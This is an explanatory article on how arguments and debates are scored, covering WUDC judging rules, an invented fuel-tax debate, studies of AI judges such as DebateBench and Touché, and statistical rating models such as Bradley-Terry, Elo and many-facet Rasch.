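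Sampling the audience means recruiting real farmers instead of asking others to imagine them. Any claim about persuasive effect requires this, but it's rare. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found only five collections whose creators had chosen raters to balance characteristics such as politics or gender. A sample can also be representative in one way but not in another. The workers in Lukin and colleagues' study had average personality scores close to the national norms, but their politics may not have been typical.

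If the sample has the wrong proportions, researchers can correct them with weights. Speech A got 1s from farmers and 5s from commuters, so for an audience that is three-quarters farmers, its weighted mean is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, below speech B. If three-quarters are commuters instead, the mean rises to 4, above B. Choosing the weights may be difficult, because whether to weight people equally or give more weight to those who would pay most of the tax is a question about values. Weights also magnify mistakes in small groups, so with only two farmers, one careless rating could change the result.

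Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the spread of scores and which group gave which scores. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) goes further by modeling individual debate.org voters, but this requires plenty of data from each person, and the study looked for voters who had responded to at least 10 debates. Even with the spread reported, a campaign choosing which speech to use still has to decide whose reactions matter most.

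If the score is meant to measure reasoning, researchers probably only need to name the audience, and a wide spread in the ratings is a reason to ask the raters what they disagree about. If it's meant to predict how the public will react, they need a sample of the public and may need to weight the ratings. Either way, they should publish the individual ratings, with enough information about the raters to group them, as far as privacy allows, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the result.

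## How is a whole debate scored?

The full transcript of a debate shows how an argument fared against an opponent, which a judge of a single speech can only imagine. In an invented debate on the motion "We should increase fuel tax", Asha argues in favour, Ben argues against, and each speaks twice.

Asha opens with three points: a higher tax would cut emissions because people burn less fuel when it costs more, it would prevent deaths from air pollution, and rebates would protect poorer households. Ben replies with the story of a nurse who drives 40 miles to her night shifts because her village has no bus. She earns slightly too much for a rebate, so the tax would cost her a lot. He accepts that the tax would cut emissions by making people burn less fuel, and says nothing about air pollution.

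In her second speech, Asha suggests a fixed rebate for every rural driver. She points out that Ben has said nothing about air pollution and argues that it should matter most, because the state can refund money but can't bring back the dead. Ben closes by returning to the nurse. He says governments often drop rebates once a tax is in place, and she will still have to get to work. He adds that lorry drivers will fill up across the border, so the tax will raise much less than Asha expects.

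Very little of this would affect a rating of Asha's opening speech alone. Ben uses the nurse to reply to Asha's point about rebates. He concedes her point about emissions, so she no longer has to prove it. He drops air pollution, which could mean that he agrees, forgot, or had no answer. His point about the border is new matter, because Asha has no speech left in which to answer it. Asha weighs one issue against another when she compares deaths with money. A judge needs rules for all of these, especially for how to count a dropped point.

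### The rules of competitive debating

At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two debate each motion, two teams on each side, and each speaker gets seven minutes. Judges follow WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*. The rules below come from the first edition, compiled for the 2015 championships. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for 2026, so some details may have changed.

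A team wins by being persuasive about what its side has to prove, within the rules. Judges must assess persuasiveness as if they were an "ordinary intelligent voter", who reads the newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge, comes from no particular country, and has no view yet on the motion. For example, if a speaker uses a technical term without explaining it, judges should discount it even if they understand it. The voter resembles Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's universal audience, but the standard is easier to apply because WUDC specifies what the voter knows.

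The ordinary voter is a standard for trained judges to apply, not a prediction of how real voters would react. WUDC judges may not reward irrational rabble-rousing just because an ordinary person would have fallen for it. *Not a judgement call* argues that laypeople shouldn't judge competitive debates, because judging is so difficult. So a panel's verdict could easily differ from an audience vote like the one in San Francisco.

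A side's burden of proof is what it has to prove. Part of it comes from the motion. Ben has to show that fuel tax shouldn't rise, but he doesn't have to show that the present tax is wrong. The rest depends on what the debaters say. WUDC gives the example of a debate about whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. One side argues that it is illegal. The other side agrees, but argues that illegal acts can be legitimate. The first side gains nothing by proving illegality further, and now has to show that illegality matters.

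| Asha and Ben's debate | How WUDC judges would treat it |
|---|---|
| Ben accepts that people would burn less fuel | Both sides now agree, so the question is how much this matters |
| Ben doesn't answer the point about air pollution | The point stands, with as much force as Asha's reasons gave it |
| Ben tells the story of the nurse | It counts as far as it gives a reason against the tax, but emotion alone earns little |
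| Asha says deaths matter more than money | Judges assess her reasons, and don't substitute their own values |
| Ben raises the border in the last speech | Judges ignore it, but don't penalise him further |

Judges also can't use their own opinions to rebut an argument when the other side has missed a flaw in it. This rule keeps the judges' knowledge from deciding the debate, but it also means that a team can win with unsound reasoning. Judges may still give little weight to a seriously implausible claim, and they always count inconsistency against a team. They might disagree about whether the revenue problem in GPT-4.1's fuel-tax speech is an inconsistency, which they would mark down, or a weakness that only the opponent can raise.

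### One debate, two winners

Suppose a judge listens to Asha and Ben and scores each speech by overall impression, on WUDC's scale from 50 to 100. Asha's speeches are clear but dry, and get 76 and 75. Ben's first speech gets 77. His second gets 81, because it is vivid and the point about the border sounds damaging. Ben wins 158 to 151.

A second judge lists the issues and decides who was ahead on each at the end.

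| Issue | What happened | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Ben accepted that people would burn less fuel | Asha |
| Air pollution | Ben never replied | Asha |
| Rural drivers | Asha offered a fixed rebate, and Ben gave a reason to doubt it would last | Ben |
| Fuel bought abroad | Ben raised it too late for a reply | Neither |

Asha wins by two issues to one. Ben lost most of his advantage because this judge ignored the border and gave Asha credit for a point nobody had discussed for long. The first judge may barely have remembered air pollution by the end.

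But the count of two to one depends on how the judge divides and weights the issues. Emissions and air pollution both depend on people burning less fuel, so a judge could treat them as one issue, and the score would be one to one. The issues may also not be equally important. If rural drivers count for 60% of the decision and the other two issues for 20% each, Ben wins by 60 to 40. Asha's best defence is that she gave a reason for putting air pollution first and Ben never challenged it. If he had argued that a fair tax can't fall hardest on people with no alternative, the judge would have had to choose between two standards.

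WUDC judging falls between these methods. Judges assess each team's contribution as a whole, and no single success or mistake automatically decides the result. But they must justify the ranking by comparing specific arguments and the replies to them. WUDC warns judges not to decide quickly and then look for reasons. Its example of a bad justification is that the later teams' arguments "really stuck with us at the end of the debate". The judge who preferred Ben may have made this mistake.

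### What happens when judges disagree?

After a WUDC debate, the judges have 15 minutes to rank the four teams. Each judge begins with a provisional ranking, and the chair then leads a discussion aimed at consensus. Judges may change their minds, but they may not bargain over places so that each of them gets part of the ranking they wanted. If they still disagree when time runs out, they vote on the disputed places, and the chair breaks any tie.

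WUDC expects judges to start with different views in close debates. Its advice to chairs covers everything from a single dissenter to "chaos", where the judges' rankings have nothing in common, but it includes no figures for how often each happens. The published results contain only the final ranking, so they can't be used to work this out. At the World Schools Debating Championships, by contrast, three judges decide independently and have one vote each, according to WSDC's 2021 training slides. A tournament that keeps those votes can count its split decisions.

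Some indirect evidence suggests the choice of judges matters. Kate Falkenstien compared teams from North America, Europe and Australasia, and found that in early knockout rounds a team was more likely to advance if the panel included a judge from its home region. The judges may have been loyal to their region, or they may have found familiar examples and styles of speaking easier to follow. Neither should affect a judge who decides as an ordinary voter with no home region would.

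The way a panel combines its judgements can also change the winner. Suppose three judges each decide a debate on three equally important issues.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Judge's winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | For | For | Against | For |
| Judge 2 | For | Against | For | For |
| Judge 3 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Majority | For | Against | Against | |

Two of the three judges think the side in favour won. But if the panel votes on each issue and then counts issues, the side against wins by two to one, even though nobody has made a mistake.

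*They were robbed! Scoring by the middlemost* (2024) proposes the second kind of counting for boxing, in which the winner is whoever most judges preferred in most rounds. In the paper's simulations, this makes it much harder for one partisan judge to change the result, because a boxer no longer benefits from a huge lead on one judge's card. The method would be harder to use in a debate because no bell separates the issues, so judges have to decide for themselves where one stops and the next begins.

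### Team ranks and speaker points

WUDC scores both teams and speakers. A team gets 3 points for ranking first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for fourth. The judges then give each speaker between 50 and 100 points. An average speech for the championships should get 75, and a speech in the low 80s has arguments that are well explained and consistently relevant.

Judges settle the ranking first, and the two speakers on a higher-ranked team must have a higher combined score than the two on a lower-ranked team. Speaker points must also reflect the majority's view, so judges can't narrow the gap to acknowledge a dissenter. Speaker points still record the margin between teams, which ranks omit. The winning team gets 3 team points whether it wins by one speaker point or twenty.

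Tournaments normally use team points to decide who reaches the knockout rounds, and speaker points only to break ties. *Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments*, which covers about 337 tournaments from 2020 to 2024, finds that ranking teams by speaker points first would have matched the knockout results better. A companion paper, *Punished for Doing Well*, simulates tournaments and finds that team points favour weaker teams at the expense of stronger ones even when judges are unbiased. It also finds that real speaker points seem biased, relative to team points, against teams who speak English as a second language. Speaker points may therefore be less fair to some speakers, even though they better predict who will win. Neither score adjusts directly for the difficulty of a team's side of the motion or the strength of its opponents.

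### Can a model predict the judges' scores?

For *DebateBench* (2025), Tiwari, Seth and colleagues collected 32 debates in the WUDC format, from tournaments including the WUDC itself. They transcribed YouTube recordings, corrected the text with a language model and checked it by hand. They then gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) the judging manual and the transcripts. The models had to predict the rankings of the four teams and eight speakers in each debate, and the points for each of the 256 speeches.

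For speaker points, the models came within 5 points of the official score about 70% of the time. That is a poor result, because the official scores vary so little. Their average is 80.25 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.69. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the share of scores less than 5 points from the average must be at least

1 − (2.69 ÷ 5)² ≈ 0.71

So someone who gave every speech 80.25 without reading any would do at least as well as the models. If the scores follow a bell curve, this person would be right about 94% of the time.

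The models were at a disadvantage because nobody told them the average score. These debates scored well above the 75 that WUDC recommends as typical, probably because recorded debates at good tournaments tend to be strong. A model that started from 75 would have scored about 5 points too low even if it understood every speech. Predicting the order of the teams avoids this problem. Tiwari and colleagues report an average error of about 1 for all three models on that task. If this means one place per team, as seems likely, the models did only slightly better than random ordering, which gives an average error of 1.25.

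Each debate has only one official result, so the data don't show how closely a second panel would have matched the first, or how well anyone could do. The official judges also heard the speeches, while the models only read them. Much stronger models have come out since, so we can learn little about current models from these results.

Length was one difficulty. Tiwari and colleagues' instructions alone, including the manual, ran to more than 18,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while some open models of 2023 could take in only 16,000 at once. *Debatrix* (2024) handled long debates by having a language model analyse the speeches one at a time, in order, and reach a verdict from its accumulated notes. It also assessed argument, use of sources and language separately. The tests used one-to-one debates from the website DebateArt and 22 competition debates with several speakers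 on each side.

Models released by 2025 could read about a million tokens, so they no longer need to split up a debate to fit it in. Working speech by speech is still useful because the notes show when a point appeared and whether anyone answered it. A reader could use them to check whether the judge had forgotten a point, such as one about air pollution.

### Scoring each turn

Touché, an annual set of competitions for programs that handle arguments, included a debating task in 2025 that scored every turn and had no overall winner. A program debated a simulated user on each of 100 topics, giving five replies per topic. Before each reply, it searched a collection of claims for arguments to use. Human annotators then decided whether the reply satisfied four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 for cooperative conversation.

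In *DS@GT at Touché*, Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025) entered six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a second part of the task, they used the same models as judges to predict the annotators' decisions.

| Maxim | Grice's idea, roughly | What the AI judges had to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more | Enough relevant information, reasons and evidence |
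| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for | Logical reasoning, with accurate and well-supported claims |
| Relation | Be relevant | A direct reply to the other side's main claims |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Clear, correct and respectful language |

The maxims suit single turns better than whole debates. Ben's reply about the nurse could pass all four, because it is informative, plausible, relevant and clear. A judge would have to look back at Asha's speech to notice what he left out.

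Here are the shares of replies that satisfied the annotators, for the organisers' simple baseline program and three of the six models:

| Program | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Baseline | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

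The length of the baseline's replies helps explain its perfect score for quality. They averaged 23 words in Miyaguchi and colleagues' trials, compared with 44 to 57 for the six models. A short reply that stays close to a claim from the collection is easy to support, while a model that elaborates will probably add something the collection doesn't contain.

### Why did the AI judges agree and still get quality wrong?

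Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, reanalyzed the data to see whether agreement between AI judges indicated accuracy. The judges did agree, with an average correlation across the maxims of 0.84 between the scores of two Claude models and 0.77 between those of two GPT models. On quantity, quality and relation, correlations between the six judges ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.91.

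On quality, though, the AI judges were poor at predicting the annotators' verdicts. Their F1 scores were between 0.21 and 0.29, while a judge that answered "yes" every time got 0.38. Replies that an AI judge passed were less likely to satisfy the annotators on quality (15% to 18%) than replies overall (about 24%).

Much of this probably comes from the baseline program, which supplied roughly half of the replies that passed the quality check. In early trials, the AI judges gave its replies low quality scores, averaging between 0.22 and 0.36. The judges seem to have preferred longer answers with more developed reasoning.

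Miyaguchi and Johnston blame the breadth of the criterion. "Quality" can mean that a claim is true, that evidence supports it, that the reasoning is valid or that the reply is useful in the debate. The judges could agree that a reply looked convincing without checking any of these separately. Another, simpler cause may be that the judges couldn't check replies against the evidence. The instructions that Miyaguchi and colleagues published gave the AI judges the topic, the opponent's argument and the reply, but not the claims that the program had found in its search, so they had to rely on how plausible the reply sounded. Models with similar training are likely to find the same things plausible.

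Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried to estimate each judge's accuracy from patterns of agreement. Their statistical method combined the six judges' votes with simple measures such as length and readability, and treated judges who often agreed with the others as more accurate. It estimated average accuracy on quality at 0.687, although the average F1 was only 0.244. These numbers are on different scales, so the gap between them overstates the method's error. More fundamentally, the method can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer. Adding information about which judges came from the same company helped only a little.

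One reply shows how AI judges can all make the same mistake. The topic was "The Earth is not flat", and the simulated user argued that the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue back, but wrote that measurements and the stars also show that the Earth is round. The reply is accurate and clear, and all six AI judges passed it on all four maxims. The annotators failed it on all four because it took the user's side, which is its only fault.

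### One winner or several scores?

Naming only a winner works for a tournament, where the result determines who goes through. But it leaves out how close the result was, which issues decided it and whether the judges agreed. It also doesn't show how good the debate was, since someone has to win even if every speech was poor. Someone trying to improve a model can learn much more from "Ben ignored air pollution and made his best point too late" than from "Ben won".

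Separate scores can give this information, but they take more work. Scoring 4,000 replies on four maxims requires 16,000 decisions. AI judges can make these cheaply, and Miyaguchi and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $1 to $134, depending on the model. Human annotators, though, have to read every reply in context.

The scores may also overlap. The reply about the round Earth lost credit for quantity, quality, relation and manner because of a single mistake. Some scores may barely distinguish the debaters. *Debatrix* reports that voters on DebateArt tended to call sources and language a tie, so the winner mostly depended on the score for argument.

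Choosing a winner from separate scores also requires choosing weights. With equal weights, GPT-4.1 beats the Touché baseline by 0.70 to 0.62. If quality counts double, the baseline wins by 0.69 to 0.59. Doubling the weight on quality seems reasonable if the aim is to inform people, but less so if it is to give students a lively opponent to practise against. Organisers should choose the weights before they see the scores, so that they can't pick ones that favour a particular program.

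## How can scores allow for a hard side, a strong opponent or a strict judge?

The programs in the Touché competition all debated the same 100 topics, so none could do well by drawing easier ones. Teams at WUDC argue the side they draw and face different opponents and judges, so a team could debate well throughout the tournament and still finish below one that had better luck.

### Four kinds of difficulty

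A debate can be hard in four ways, which affect the scores differently.

| What is hard | Example | Effect on speaker points | Effect on who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motion | Both sides have to explain how central banks set interest rates | Lower for both sides | Little, if it is equally hard for both |
| One side of the motion | One side has to defend a tax on bicycles | Lower for that side | That side loses more often |
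| The opponent | Asha meets a world champion | Possibly lower, because more of her points get good replies | She loses more often |
| The material, for the judge | The debate turns on a long dispute about statistics | Less reliable | The better debater wins less often |

A strict judge may understand everything and still give a speech 70 when a colleague would give it 78. If she is equally strict with both sides, she lowers everyone's speaker points without changing who wins. A confused judge, by contrast, decides some debates by chance, which helps the weaker debater.

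Wins and losses already allow for hard motions and strict judges, because both debaters face the same motion and judge, but they don't allow for hard sides or strong opponents. Scores for individual speeches may need correcting for all four.

### Grading arguments singly or in pairs

Having judges compare two arguments instead of grading each one can reduce the effect of their strictness, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which is better.

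Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, compared arguments in pairs because they thought a score for a single argument would depend too much on the reader's beliefs. They made 16,927 pairs from comments on two debate websites and paid five online workers to compare each pair. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, so workers couldn't just choose the side they agreed with.

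In one pair about compulsory physical education, the first argument claimed that 112,000 people had died from lack of exercise so far in 2011, and the second insulted the children of rich parents. Four workers preferred the first, mostly because it used a statistic or mentioned health, and the fifth called it a tie because neither argument cited evidence. Workers were instructed not to judge whether claims were true, so an invented statistic could have helped just as much.

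Habernal and Gurevych didn't report kappa, because other researchers had disputed whether such measures of agreement suit online workers. Instead, they report that in a pilot, the best-ranked worker for each pair chose the estimated correct answer 93.5% of the time. This makes agreement look better than it was, because it counts only the best worker for each pair and the "correct" answers came from the workers' own votes.

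In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM collected about 6,300 short arguments, had workers grade each one separately, and then had workers compare 14,000 pairs from the same set.

| | Singly | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would you recommend that a friend use this argument as it is in a speech? | Which of the two would most people prefer? |
| Average kappa between workers | 0.10 | 0.42 |
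| Correlation between two separate sets of answers | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The comparison between pairs and single scores isn't fair, although pairs look much more reliable. Toledo and colleagues only used pairs whose single scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most pairs probably had a clear winner. The correlation of 0.81 comes from repeating only pairs on which at least 70% of the workers had agreed the first time. Workers also answered different questions, giving their own recommendation in one task and guessing what most people would think in the other.

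Single grades can be useful despite a kappa near 0.1 if enough people give them. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, had ten workers answer yes or no for each of 30,497 arguments. Kappa was only 0.12. But when they split the ten workers into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. A standard formula estimates the reliability of all ten together from the correlation r between the halves:

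reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r) = 0.84 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.59

Gretz and colleagues also checked how often the argument with the higher single score won a direct comparison, leaving out pairs on which workers were closely divided. It won 66% of the time when the scores differed by 0.25 or less, 74% when they differed by up to 0.5, and 90% when they differed by up to 0.75. So single scores are good enough to separate strong arguments from weak ones, and direct comparison is most useful when the scores are close.

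Direct comparison can take many judgments, though. If these arguments were evenly spread over both sides of the 71 topics, there would be about 3.3 million pairs to compare, but judges can skip most of them. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, AI judges ranked 1,271 arguments by comparing 13,952 pairs, less than 2% of all possible pairs.

Comparisons also don't show whether either argument is good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which covers 1.8 million votes in which people compared two chatbots' answers, counts a vote of "both are bad" as half a win for each chatbot, the same as an ordinary tie.

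### From wins to strengths

Ranking debaters from an incomplete set of results requires an assumption about how the results relate to one another. The usual assumption comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Suppose Asha wins three debates against Ben for every one she loses, and Ben wins two against Chen for every one he loses. Bradley and Terry's model assumes that these odds multiply, so Asha should beat Chen six times for every loss. This works for any number of debaters if each has a positive number s, and the odds that A beats B are s of A divided by s of B. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction. If θ is the natural logarithm of s, then

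ln(chance that A wins ÷ chance that B wins) = θ(A) − θ(B)

The left side is called the log-odds, and θ is the debater's strength. Solving for the chance that A wins gives

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.10 gives 75%, or odds of three to one.

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual results most probable. With these strengths, each debater's expected number of wins against the opponents they faced equals the number they won. Someone who wins half her debates against strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than someone who wins half against weak ones. An undefeated debater would have infinite strength, which researchers can prevent with a small penalty for extreme values, like the one in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026).

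Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The odds depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 50 points to everyone's rating doesn't change them.

### Adding a term for the side

The model above allows for strong opponents but not for hard sides. One more term, g, can represent the proposer's advantage on a particular motion:

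ln(chance that A wins ÷ chance that B wins) = θ(A) − θ(B) + g, if A proposes

The proposer's advantage in log-odds, g, is subtracted when A opposes. Suppose Asha and Ben are equally good, and the proposer wins 75% of debates between equals on their motion, so g is ln 3, or 1.10. If Asha proposes in all of their first 20 debates, she should win about 15. A model without g would attribute her extra wins to skill and rate her about 190 Elo points above Ben. If they then swap sides for another 20 debates, she should win about five. Each would then have about 20 wins out of 40, and the apparent difference in strength would disappear.

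The same results also give the size of the side advantage. Call Asha's lead in strength d. Her log-odds are d + g when she proposes and d − g when she opposes. So d is half the sum of the two log-odds, and g is half the difference:

d = (1.10 − 1.10) ÷ 2 = 0

g = (1.10 + 1.10) ÷ 2 = 1.10

Swapping sides and adding up the wins is fair to equal debaters, but it can understate the difference between unequal ones. Suppose Asha wins 90% of debates against Ben when she proposes and 50% when she opposes. Her log-odds are 2.20 and 0, so d and g are both 1.10, and she would win 75% of debates on a motion that favours neither side. But if she takes each side equally often on this motion, she wins only 70%. If a motion were so one-sided that the proposer always won, everyone would finish on 50%, however good they were.

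### Tournaments between language models

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. Each pair of models debated 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, twice each, swapping roles the second time. GPT-4 judged the debates. A model won a topic only if it won both debates, and otherwise the topic was a draw.

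GPT-4 judged the debates and was also one of the debaters, and it came first. The final ranking put 33 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Three students each read 50 debates between two of the models and agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 43, 41 and 38 of them.

Moniri and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself, and 203 of the 225 topics ended in a draw. If both roles had been equally easy and the verdicts independent, only about half would have been draws. Either one role had a very large advantage, or the models wrote much the same debate twice. Reversing the roles changed both the side and the speaking order, so we can't tell whether any advantage came from an easier case or from, say, having the last word. Separating these effects would take four debates, one for each combination of side and order.

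*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) gave two models deliberately unequal roles. It took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and removed the wrong options. One model defended the official answer. The other was told this answer was wrong and had to invent and defend an alternative. GPT-4o, which was not told which answer was official, chose a winner after two to five rounds. If it was still undecided after five, the model defending the official answer won.

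Each of eleven models debated every other model in both roles on all 50 questions. This design, called a double round robin, produced 5,500 debates, and each model took part in 1,000 of them.

| Model | Correct answers on the ordinary test | Debates won, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
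| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

The two rankings are similar, but debating is a different skill from answering. Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its score on the ordinary test from 50% to 82%, but the trained copy won only 46% of its debates against the original. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3, even when defending the official answer.

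Win rates by role give a rough estimate of the side advantage. Against DeepSeek V3, the original Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of debates as the defender and 12% as the challenger. The defender's advantage is half the difference between the log-odds of these two rates (−1.27 and −1.99), or 0.36. By this estimate, the defender would win about 59% of debates between equal models. The estimate is very uncertain because Llama won only 11 debates as the defender and six as the challenger.

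Cao and Zhao also tested seven AI judges on four of the models. Six judges ranked the models in the same order. The seventh, Mistral 7B, kept failing to give its verdict in the required format, so the software gave the win to the defender by default. The four models finished with 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins out of 300. Because every model had defended equally often, the default wins produced a near tie instead of a false ranking.

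The judges that ranked the debaters in the same order differed on how far apart they were. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the strongest debater won 78% of its debates and the weakest won 20%. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the figures were 56% and 42%, probably because Llama was less able to judge the material. A 100-point rating gap from one judge therefore may not mean the same as a 100-point gap from another.

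In a round robin, every model plays every other, so the number of matches grows quickly and reaches 496 with 32 models. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) instead uses a Swiss-style tournament, in which models tend to meet opponents of similar skill. With 32 models, this would take five rounds, or 80 matches. But a strong model then faces stronger opponents than a weak one does, so its number of wins understates its strength. Ratings that account for the strength of each opponent can correct for this.

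A side can also be hard for one model and easy for another. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) first records each model's view, then has every pair of models argue both sides. It rates models separately for debates in which they argue for their own view and debates in which they argue against it, and finds that they do better when they argue for it. Swapping sides gives every model the same sides to argue, but if most motions suit one model's views, a single term for the motion can't fully describe that model's advantage.

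### Correcting for strict judges

Someone who wants to know whether a speech deserves a 4 out of 5 needs a score for the speech itself, so judges' strictness matters again. The many-facet Rasch model estimates it from the scores. The model extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and John Linacre set it out in 1989. A facet is anything that affects the scores systematically, such as the debater, the motion or the judge. In a debate, the model could be

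ln(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = ability − motion difficulty − judge severity − step k

The last term is how hard it is to get from one score to the next, since moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than from 2 to 3. If one side of the motion is harder to argue than the other, each side can have its own difficulty.

In the simplest case, suppose everyone speaks on the same side of one motion, and two judges, Carla and Dev, pass or fail each speech. Carla judges Asha, Dev judges Ben, and both judge the same speeches by Chen.

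| Debater | Share Carla passes | Share Dev passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 80% (odds of 4 to 1) | 50% (1 to 1) |
| Asha | 80% (4 to 1) | |
| Ben | | 67% (2 to 1) |

Asha has passed more often than Ben. But Chen's results show that Dev is stricter, because his odds of passing fall from 4 to 1 with Carla to 1 to 1 with Dev. The difference in severity is ln 4, or 1.39. Using the odds for Asha and Ben,

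Ben's ability − Asha's ability = ln 2 − ln 4 + 1.39 = 0.69

So Ben is the better debater, and the model predicts that Carla would pass 89% of his speeches.

This works only because both judges heard Chen. Without him, we couldn't tell whether Ben was a good debater with a strict judge or a poor one with a lenient judge. Raising Dev's severity and Ben's ability by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged, so having Dev judge more speeches by Ben wouldn't help.

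Sick (2013), in *Rasch Measurement in Language Education Part 7*, discusses a speech contest whose organisers divided 51 students between three rooms, each with its own panel of three teachers, and gave prizes to the three highest scorers. If no student spoke in two rooms and no teacher moved, we can't tell from the scores whether the winners spoke better or had more lenient judges.

The overlap can be small or indirect. If Carla and Dev share some debaters, and Dev and a third judge share others, all three judges are connected. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) describes a German writing exam with 18 raters. One of them marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, and without these extra marks the raters would have split into three unconnected groups. With so few shared essays, though, one odd mark can distort the comparison. Motions need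 overlap too, because if only the finalists debate a motion, its difficulty is hard to separate from their ability.

The corrections in Eckes's exam were large. Although the raters had extensive training, the strictest would have given an average candidate 3.00 on a four-level scale, and the most lenient 4.23. Raw averages could hide these differences in strictness. Two raters gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48, but the first was much stricter and happened to mark better essays. They would have given an average candidate 3.15 and 3.94 respectively.

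AI judges differ in strictness too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 of them on essays from a Brazilian exam and finds that their strictness varies by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Changing the version of a model shifted its strictness by as much as 133 points. Researchers who update their AI judge should therefore treat it as a new judge and have it regrade some old speeches. Otherwise, they may blame the debater for lower scores that come from a stricter judge.

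The equation above still leaves out the opponent. Eckes lists a version for spoken exams that includes how hard each interviewer makes the interview. Debate organisers could add a similar term for opponents, but they would need debaters who faced several opponents.

The model also assumes that a strict judge is equally strict with everyone. If Dev is harsh only towards speakers who tell stories, one number for his severity will correct some scores too much and others too little. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating this kind of poor fit as information about the judges, the questions or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model until it fits. Judges should also score separately. Eckes warns that judges who have to reach consensus can make their scores look more reliable than they are. WUDC judges decide scores by consensus, so their scores are poorly suited to estimating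 how strict each judge is.

### Circles, pools and biased judges

Giving each debater a single strength score makes sense only if the results form a consistent order. Suppose Asha beats Ben in 70% of their debates, Ben beats Chen in 70%, and Chen beats Asha in 70%. Perhaps each has a style that works against one opponent and fails against the other. Bradley and Terry's model gives all three the same strength and predicts that each debater has a 50% chance of winning any debate, even though one debater in each pair wins 70% of the time.

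The ratings then also depend on who else enters. If two more debaters arrive who argue exactly like Ben, Asha will win 60% of her debates in a full round robin and Chen will win 40%, so she will rank well above him even though he usually beats her.

Circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem fairly rare in the data on arguments. Toledo and colleagues checked 892 sets of three arguments and found a consistent order in 96.2%. Random choices would give 75%, and they had chosen pairs with clearly different scores, so the result is good but less impressive than it looks. Habernal and Gurevych set ties aside, then built an order for each topic, starting with the most reliable comparisons. About 35 of the remaining 400 comparisons per topic contradicted it. They removed these from the version of the dataset meant to have a strict order, so that version can't be used to show that circles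 are rare.

Cao and Zhao found only one slight inconsistency among their 11 models. They suggest placing a new model by a kind of binary search, in which it debates a model in the middle of the ranking, then one in the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. That should work when models differ as much as theirs did. Among closely matched models, one unlucky result could put the new model in the wrong half of the ranking.

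They also found that adding one model to the pool raised DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry rating from 1,963 to 1,981. They preferred another rating system, TrueSkill, in which its score fell only from 492.0 to 489.4. But the two systems use different scales, and a change in rating matters only if it changes the gaps between the models that were already in the pool. If all of them had risen by 18 points, their Bradley-Terry comparison would be the same.

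More debates make ratings more precise, but they don't remove a judge's bias. If one model wins 55% of 100 debates, its lead is 35 Elo points, give or take about 70. After 10,000 debates with the same share of wins, the margin of error is about 7. If the judge prefers longer speeches and the model writes longer ones, the extra debates give a more precise measure of that preference. Swapping sides doesn't help, because the model writes long speeches on both sides. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* limits each argument to 150 words to reduce this bias.

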